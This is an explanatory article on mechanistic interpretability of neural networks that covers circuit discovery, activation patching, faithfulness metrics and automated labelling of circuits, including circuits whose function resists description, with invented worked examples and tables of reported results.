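# Neural-network circuits that work but cannot be named

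## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to name one?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. A large language model is a neural network that takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its designers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but a training algorithm sets the weights, so the designers do not know beforehand what any particular part of the finished network will do.

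Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to describe a neural network's internal calculations in terms people can follow. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a set of internal units and the connections between them that produces a given behaviour. Researchers can often show that a circuit matters by interfering with it and seeing the output change. Saying in words what the circuit computes is a separate task, and they do not always manage it. "Unlabelled circuit" is a working description for a circuit that researchers have shown to matter but have not been able to explain in words.

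### The claim that circuits can be understood

The programme goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay about image recognition in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network, where a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons (sometimes a single one). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues added that both features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood". They acknowledged the risk by comparing their claims with the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

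Their best evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curved lines at a particular angle. The weights that feed such a neuron from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer are laid out in the shape of a curve. They are positive where a short piece of curve would fit the longer one and negative for pieces that run the opposite way. A person can see how the neuron detects curves by looking at these weights. The team also set the weights by hand, following their own description, and got a detector that behaved much like the original.

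The same essay also reported polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team found no visual property that all three shared. Such neurons quickly make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each has a single weight for 25 possible relations.

### Why neurons are often the wrong unit

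The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. The network can represent red, green and blue as three arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads the amount of red by measuring how far the stored point lies along the red arrow. Pure blue gives a red reading of minus one half, which the non-linear function turns into the correct value, zero. When red and blue occur together, each reads one half instead of one, and when all three occur at equal strength, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works as long as few colours occur at once.

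Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another rises exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the room for extra features grows fast. But storing features this way causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes only cautious claims about how far its results apply to real networks. A later textbook-style account,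 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats polysemantic neurons as a natural result of storing features this way and not necessarily as a fault in training.

If features are directions shared across many neurons, researchers need another way to define what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues rejected defining a feature as a property of the input that people can understand. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises, and that structure should still count. They preferred to define a feature as any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, but it allows for features that have no name.

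### From activations to a graph

Researchers pull features out of superposition by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations of the model under study as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Training penalises the difference between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. It also penalises the amount of feature activity, to keep the sum short.

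A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one place, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It predicts a layer's output from its input, also using a few active features. This makes it possible to trace how features in one layer drive features in later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all the layers after it. This transcoder replaces the model's MLP layers, which process information at each token, but not the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Its dictionary contains millions of features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one token.

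The team used these pieces to build attribution graphs, each for a single prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs. The edges show how much each node contributed to the next, calculated from the feature's activation and the weights along the way. Because the transcoder is an imperfect imitation, the graph also needs error nodes, which nobody can interpret, to account for whatever part of the model's activity the features fail to reproduce.

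Even a pruned graph often holds hundreds of nodes, so researchers group nodes that play the same role into supernodes. The grouping depends on the prompt. In one example, the model had to complete an acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to that word in different cases and contexts. All three fed the same later nodes, and the only relevant information they carried on this prompt was that the word begins with D, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one unit. They tried to automate such grouping but found no automatic method that met all their needs, so supernodes depend partly on researchers' judgement.

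### A circuit with a name: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the standard example of successful naming in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigns a 98% probability to "Austin". A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

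The team grouped the features after looking at which texts activated each one and which tokens it promoted. The "capital" group contained features for the word itself and for the idea in several languages, including one that was active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. A "say a capital" group pushed the output towards names of capitals in general. A "say Austin" group pushed it towards the token "Austin", and included a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas. The "Texas" group contained features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. No single feature in this group represented simply "Texas", and the label describes what they jointly contribute on this prompt.

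In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas group, while the word "capital" activates the "say a capital" group. Together, these two groups raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group. A direct edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing the Texas group.

All this describes the imitation, so the team tested it on the model itself by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals.

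Then came a swap. The team ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features now stood for California, and went back to the Dallas prompt. There they suppressed the Texas group and switched on the California one. The model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places:

| Group put in place of Texas | City in the prompt that supplied it | Strength of the injected group | Model's top answer |
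|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

This is good evidence for the name. The researchers fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effect, and "the state in question" predicts a specific new answer for each swap, which a vaguer description would not. Swapping in places that are not US states took a much stronger intervention, so the slot in the circuit may fit states better than countries and empires. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that some of an intervention's effects on other features follow automatically from how they carry it out, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

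*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reused the Dallas and Oakland prompts and found a similar split between early and late layers. Features in early layers, at layer 6.3 on average, carried over fairly well when the city changed, with a transfer rate of 64%. Features that promote one particular answer were in later layers, at layer 16.4 on average.

The Dallas example is a favourable case, and "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents it as one. The paper reports that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

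### Four ways of not understanding

"Nobody knows what this circuit does" can describe four quite different situations.

One feature in a circuit may have no label because the texts on which it is active have nothing obvious in common. Researchers can still work out what the circuit does. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they kept in the "Michael Jordan" group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because on that prompt it played the same role as the other features in the group.

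Every feature in a group may have a label while the group as a whole has none, because its readout, the quantity it passes on to later computation, has not been identified. For example, a researcher could correctly label each of the three "Digital" features as a form of the word "digital" and still be unable to explain the acronym, since the later features depend only on the initial letter. The shared property was easy to spot here, but in a larger group it may not be, and the researcher would then have a list of accurate labels that together do not describe the circuit.

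Researchers may also know how a circuit affects behaviour without knowing the intermediate quantity. Suppose the Dallas team had found only that suppressing a certain group stops the model from saying "Austin". They would have known that the group matters for this answer, but they would have had no reason to expect any swap to produce "Sacramento". Similarly, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a single feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. Describing those inputs would require approximating everything the model computes on the way to that feature.

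Finally, researchers may have no labels for a circuit's parts and may not have linked the whole circuit to any behaviour. Activity that ends up in error nodes comes close to this case.

An unlabelled circuit is one whose effect researchers have demonstrated but whose readout they cannot state. It can be a group of features that have individual labels but no joint description, or a group known only by its effect on behaviour. The term excludes single features without labels and activity that nobody has yet linked to an effect.

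### What a good name has to do

A circuit's name should let someone who has not seen the data predict when the circuit will be active and what changing it will do. Olah and colleagues similarly wrote in 2020 that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the result of editing its weights.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposes two tests for the label of a single neuron. In the observational test, a neuron labelled "years between 2000 and 2003" should be active on all the inputs that the label picks out and on no others. Inactivity on "2001" counts against the label, and so does activity on "pizza". The intervention test needs a task that depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's value, and inserts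 that value into the run about 2023. If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron may well be active whenever a year appears, but the model does not use it to work out this answer.

A label can correctly describe the inputs that activate a feature but omit the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. A label based on its inputs would describe that topic, but when researchers amplify the feature, the model moves towards the concept of war. A usable description needs both facts: the feature promotes "war" in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

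The wording of a label matters too, because a vague enough label fits almost any result. Huang and colleagues quote a machine-written label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and ask whether it includes the question mark. Over 30% of the labels in the collection they audited contain the phrase "related to", which makes it hard to say which observations would count against those labels.

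Most names will pass these tests only in part. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the labels, since the tens digit stayed correct and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Knowing that a pathway is named "final digit" therefore lets us predict which part of the answer will go wrong, but not reliably which wrong digit will appear.

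## How can a circuit be found before anyone knows what it means?

To find a circuit, researchers need a set of prompts, a number that measures the behaviour they want to study, and a way to change one internal unit at a time. They can then rank the units by how much changing each one affects the number. They do not need to know what any unit represents, so they can find a whole circuit and measure its effects before anyone has tried to describe it.

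### Swapping one activation at a time

The basic experiment is activation patching, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, explain with the phrases "The teacher" and "The teachers". The number to measure, m, is the log-probability of "are" as the next word minus the log-probability of "is". A researcher runs the model on both phrases and stores the activations. She then runs "The teacher" again, but sets one unit, a, to the value a′ that it had on "The teachers". The unit's effect is the change in m:

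effect of a = m("The teacher", with a set to a′) − m("The teacher")

A large effect means that the unit influences the choice between the two verb forms. The researcher can learn this without looking at any text that activates the unit, but her choice of phrases involves some human knowledge. Because the phrases differ only in grammatical number, the experiment will miss a unit that only signals that a verb is coming.

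At first, researchers ran such experiments by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated them in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are large components, such as attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer), and whose edges are flows of information between them. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input, removing the edges that aren't needed for the task (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). It usually decides whether to remove an edge by measuring how far the model's output probabilities shift when it patches that edge, and the edges that remain are the circuit.

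Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered most of the circuit in cases where people had already found it by hand. It also found the outline of a new circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to predict gendered pronouns. But ACDC automates only the search. The team left automating the study of what each part does, for example by varying the altered prompts, to future work.

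### Estimating every effect at once

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every unit, which takes too long when a dictionary holds many thousands of features. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient g of m with respect to a unit is the rate at which m changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all units together. The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at this rate all the way from a to a′:

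effect of a ≈ g × (a′ − a)

Often there is no natural second prompt. Researchers can then ask what would happen if the unit's activation were zero. The estimated change in m is −g × a, so the unit's contribution to the score is:

contribution of a ≈ a × g

The estimate is inaccurate where the response is not linear. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most features but too low in some of the earliest parts of the model. They got better results by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activation values, a method called integrated gradients. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead use RelP, which holds parts of the non-linear calculations fixed at their values on each prompt so that the rest is linear. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

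The researcher then sets a threshold and keeps the units whose effects exceed it. To connect them, she estimates how much of an upstream unit u's effect on the score passes through a downstream unit d:

effect of the edge from u to d ≈ (gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u′ − u)

Some of u's influence on d may pass through units between them. Marks and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice. Arora and colleagues block the gradient in the MLP layers in between for the same reason. Finally, the researcher prunes the graph by removing weak edges and any unit that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

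### Scoring the whole circuit

Units that matter one at a time may not be enough to do the task together, so researchers also test the circuit as a whole. They ablate everything outside it, usually by fixing each unit at its average activation over the dataset, and measure m again. This gives the circuit score. Ablating all the units, including those in the circuit, gives the ablated score. Then:

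faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it adds nothing. For completeness, researchers do the reverse and ablate the circuit while leaving the rest of the model running:

completeness = (score without the circuit − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

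Despite the name, a low completeness value is good. At 0, the rest of the model contributes nothing to the task.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a tiny network has four features, A, B, C and D, and its score is 2 + 2C + 1.5B + 0.5D. C equals A − 1 when A is above 1, and zero otherwise. On some prompt, A is 4 and B and D are both 1, so C is 3 and the full score is 10. Ablating a feature here means setting it to zero, so the score with all four ablated is 2.

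| Feature (invented) | Activation | Gradient | Estimated contribution | Actual drop when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The estimate for A is too high because raising A from 0 to 1 does nothing. Averaging the gradient along the way corrects this. The gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the distance and 2 for the rest, so its average is 1.5 and the corrected estimate is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

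With a threshold of 1, the circuit consists of A, B and C. The edge from A to C has an estimated effect of 2 × 1 × 4 = 8, so it stays. Ablating D leaves a score of 9.5, so faithfulness is 7.5/8, or 0.94. Ablating the circuit instead leaves 2.5, so completeness is 0.5/8, or 0.06. A threshold of 2 would also remove B, making the circuit smaller and easier to study but lowering its faithfulness to 0.75. All these numbers would be the same whether A stood for plural nouns or for something no one could describe.

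### Thousands of circuits without a human hypothesis

Marks and colleagues applied this procedure to sparse autoencoder features in two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion). The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. About 100 nodes reproduced most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 reproduced most of Gemma's. When the team built circuits from neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 neurons for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma to reach half of each model's performance.

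These figures somewhat overstate how well the features perform. The team left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early units tend to handle specific words and the test sentences used different ones. The circuits also include error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Faithfulness fell sharply when the team removed those from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), so some of the performance comes from them.

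The need to label nodes by hand also limited the size of the circuits. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", the team chose a threshold that left only 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. They could then describe a plausible procedure in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the intervening clause starts and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. But each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the description covers a circuit that reproduces about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

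In these experiments, people still chose the behaviour. Marks and colleagues then removed that step too, using Pythia-70M and a large collection of text called The Pile. They kept places in the text where the model predicted the next token correctly and with high confidence, and dropped those where the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the passage, since the model could have copied it (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024, an earlier version of the same paper).

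For each remaining prediction, the team recorded a list of numbers describing what happened inside the model. In one version, the numbers were gradients with respect to the model's weights, which show how training on that example would change them. A clustering algorithm then grouped predictions with similar lists, on the assumption that the model makes them in similar ways. The largest runs sorted 100,000 predictions. The team then traced a circuit for each cluster, using the log-probability of the correct next token as the score and zero as the replacement value. This produced thousands of circuits for behaviours nobody had specified in advance.

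Some clusters are easy to recognise. One contains sequences that count upwards, such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". Its circuit combines features that advance any number or letter by one with narrower features that detect a repeated pattern and copy a particular number from it. Another cluster contains places where the next word is "to" before a verb. Its circuit contains two mechanisms, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to", where an object comes before "to". The circuit revealed this distinction, which was not obvious from the text alone.

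No one knows how many of the thousands of circuits make this much sense. Marks and colleagues write that the clusters generally expose interesting behaviours and that the circuits can provide useful insights, but they give no success rate and call the evaluation of both "an important open problem". They published the collection without labels and annotated only a few examples. No one has yet tried to label the rest, so they are not evidence that labelling fails.

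The only interpretability ratings are for single features. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from an online community of machine-learning researchers to rate individual units from 0 to 100. Random neurons scored 32.6 on average and random autoencoder features 52.8. The 30 most influential features in a verb-agreement circuit scored 62.3, and the equivalent group for guessing professions from biographies scored 81.5. Features with a strong effect on these tasks therefore seem easier to interpret than average, but people had chosen both tasks because they understood them.

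### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had cited the poor results for neurons in these comparisons as a reason to train dictionaries of features. Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference came from which numbers were counted as neurons. An MLP layer expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each and then mixes the results into a shorter list. Earlier studies had used the shorter list as their "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the numbers before the mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this works because the non-linear function acts on each number separately, which makes it useful to keep distinct information in distinct neurons.

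Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the same kind of verb-agreement tasks. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features, but switching to RelP closed the gap. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. When the researchers pruned the edges between the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to get faithfulness above 80%, so a circuit with few nodes can still have far more connections than anyone could read.

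Neurons are part of the model itself, so using them avoids training a second network and leaves no error nodes. Labelling them is still not easy. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example and traced 257 neurons with high contributions. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they amplified or suppressed each group, five of the six changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggested, but the "state" group did not change it.

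The match between two different models is striking, but it rests on under a tenth of the circuit's neurons, and the researchers knew which groups they hoped to find. The other 234 neurons may still be interpretable. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

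### How much does a successful test prove?

A faithfulness score is an average, so a high score can hide large differences between the circuit and the model on individual prompts. It also doesn't show how well a random circuit of the same size would do. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests to address such problems and applied them to six known circuits.

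Two of the circuits came from synthetic networks compiled from short programs, so the researchers knew the correct circuit. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that occurred earlier, such as adding "ley" to "Petunia Durs" after "Vernon Dursley" has appeared. The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit picks a later year to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

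The three strictest tests check for ideal properties. For equivalence, the circuit should outscore the full model on about half the prompts, give or take ten percentage points. For independence, the model's score without the circuit should have no statistical relationship with the full model's score. For minimality, removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers added at random.

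| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |

None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test, even though it allows large differences on individual prompts as long as they go in both directions. The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 Small, and the other two came from toy models. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful. Anyone trying to explain every connection in these circuits would have spent much of the effort on parts that hardly matter.

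The circuits did much better against random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model's edges, so chance is a poor explanation for their performance. This is compatible with the earlier result, because researchers had found parts of the model that matter for the task but had not identified exactly which parts make up the mechanism.

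The damage from ablation also depends partly on what replaces the missing activity. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, such as one with 1901 in place of 1973, removing the greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, including the circuit. The same thing happened with the indirect-object circuit, but the effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. An unlabelled circuit that looks important under one kind of ablation therefore needs to be tested under another.

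These tests also cannot show what the circuit does on other prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an ablation supports a claim about the prompts and type of intervention researchers used, and does not show that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises. They cite an earlier case in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit proved brittle when the prompts changed. Researchers can use a good label to choose which new prompts to try, but without one they have to sample widely and hope to find the cases where the circuit behaves differently.

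Finally, other parts of a model may compensate for the part that researchers remove. Suppose the invented network above had a fifth feature, E, that is inactive while C is active but adds 5 points when C falls to zero. Ablating C would now lower the score by only 1, although C supplies 6 points when the network runs normally. The gradient estimate would still be 6, since a small change in C does not activate E. The circuit of A, B and C would keep its faithfulness of 0.94, but its completeness would rise from 0.06 to 0.69. From this poor completeness score, the researcher could tell that something outside the circuit can do the task. She would have to check whether E is active on an ordinary run to find out whether it normally does the task or only takes over after the ablation.

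## How is a circuit given a label, and how is the label tested?

A search for a circuit returns a list of influential features, and someone then has to work out what they do. A researcher doing this by hand, as the Dallas team did, looks at the passages on which each feature is most active and the output tokens it most promotes. If a feature is active on words such as "in" and "the" just before the name of a capital, she will probably label it "say a capital".

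The list of promoted tokens comes from the weights alone, so it needs no example texts. Researchers compute it by multiplying the direction that the feature writes by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. This works best for features near the output, because a feature in an early layer acts mostly through later features, and the list leaves that influence out.

Labelling a graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which cites Lindsey and colleagues. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take one person six months to a year of full-time work, so several teams have tried using language models to do the labelling.

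### Turning a label into a prediction

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard automatic test for automatically generated labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One language model, the explainer, reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a label. Another, the simulator, receives the label and the passages without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the label doesn't help predict the activations.

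Take an invented feature and the sentence "We drove from Dallas to Houston". The feature's activation is 9 on "Dallas", 6 on "Houston" and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the simulator predicts 10 for every word that fits the label and 0 for the rest:

| Label (invented) | Words that fit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in Texas | Dallas, Houston | 0.97 |
| The word "Dallas" | Dallas | 0.80 |
| Capitalised words | We, Dallas, Houston | 0.69 |

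The label "cities" would also score 0.97, because the sentence contains no city outside Texas. The score can distinguish two labels only if the test passages include cases that fit one label but not the other.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues replaced it with simpler tasks. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and several passages and identifies which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores and take much less compute to produce.

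All three are observational tests of a single feature. Circuit labels also need tests of a feature's effect and of whole groups.

### ADAG: grouping neurons by what they read and write

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for circuits made of neurons. They object that the usual evidence, top-activating passages and promoted tokens, describes a neuron at the token where it is active, although the cause of its activity may lie much earlier in the text and its effect much later. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

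ADAG gives each neuron two profiles on every prompt, computed with the same activation-times-gradient estimate used to find circuits. The input profile records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity. The output profile records how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely answer.

The next step is to compare neurons. Let a be the similarity of two neurons' input profiles and b the similarity of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. ADAG combines them with the harmonic mean:

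similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. So two neurons count as similar only if they respond to the same things and have the same effect. This separates a neuron that responds to "Dallas" by promoting "Austin" from one that responds by suppressing "Austin". ADAG averages the harmonic mean over all the prompts on which both neurons appear.

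Spectral clustering then treats the neurons as a network, with stronger links between more similar neurons, and divides it where the links are weak. The researchers choose the number of clusters. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of neuron pairs inside a cluster had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with 14.4% with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

Finally, language models write several descriptions of each cluster's inputs and several of its outputs. A simulator tries to reconstruct the profiles from each description, and ADAG keeps the best-scoring description of each kind. Another model condenses these two descriptions into a label of a few words.

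To compare these descriptions with a person's, Arora and colleagues took eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit that people had assembled earlier. An expert annotator and the language models described the same groups from the same evidence, and the simulators scored both. The average correlations were:

| Description of | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

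The comparison gives the language models an advantage. They made 20 attempts at each group, and the table counts only the one that scored highest on the measure it reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and simulated the output descriptions, so it may have done well partly because the descriptions were in its own style. The averages also hide some large differences. For the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the human description scored 0.665 and the best machine-written one scored 0.437.

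Some labels from the full pipeline still predicted what an intervention would do. The team sorted the neurons for a set of state-capital questions into 64 clusters and set one cluster at a time to zero. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. On a question about a city in Georgia, the model tended to answer "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Zeroing the cluster labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer. Most of the other clusters had little effect on their own.

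### Describing features first and grouping them afterwards

The pipeline that Patel and colleagues built is simpler. They used Gemma-2-2B and a separate transcoder for each layer. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, does all the labelling:

1. It describes each feature from five activating passages and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses.
2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes supernodes and names them.
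3. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each one to a supernode or leaving it ungrouped.
4. It reviews the result, merges supernodes that mean the same thing and drops those that seem irrelevant to the prompt.

This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

The team tested the pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the pipeline failed to group them. In the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling their activity raised it, so the groups affect the answer.

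This is a good result for a method that uses few resources, but researchers already knew what the intermediate step should be, and it has an ordinary name that appears in the descriptions of individual features. GPT-5 mini is also instructed to prefer specific names of places and people, with "say California" as an example of a good label, which favours this kind of case.

To try a more open-ended use, Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Another language model rated the graphs for interest, people read the top ten, and two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When the team let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been preparing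 the name of a river.

The team compared their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated, using detection scoring adapted to groups. In the feature test, a judge reads a description of a group and picks the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In the text test, the judge picks the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group. A language model wrote all the group descriptions, so the tests compare ways of grouping features and don't evaluate the names people gave their groups.

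| How the features were grouped | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By the pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| By the pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline scores higher on the feature test, but the test favors it. The judge matches a feature's description to a group's description, and the pipeline formed its groups by sorting those same descriptions. People also group features by their role in the graph. On one prompt, the feature that responds to "synergy" belongs with "Michael Jordan" because it drives the same later features, but a judge who saw only its description would reject it. The two ways of grouping score about the same on the text test, which uses the features' real activity.

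### Coherent groups that miss the mechanism

The same pipeline failed on addition. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers, then used a language model to sort the resulting 1,885 supernode names by type. The model classed 1,228 (65%) as names for text in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign. Another 542 (29%) described producing a number, 103 fitted no category, and only 12 (under 1%) named an arithmetic mechanism.

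The graphs for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, for example, had supernodes with labels such as "digit tokens", "plus sign" and "year digits". None was labelled as a step that carries a digit, estimates the size of the total or looks up the sum of two digits.

The groups still did well on the automated tests. On 20 of the addition graphs, the judge picked the right feature 87% of the time, against 10% for guessing, and anyone who saw only that result would have concluded that the labelling had worked. The result on the text test was weaker, at 70% against 50% for guessing.

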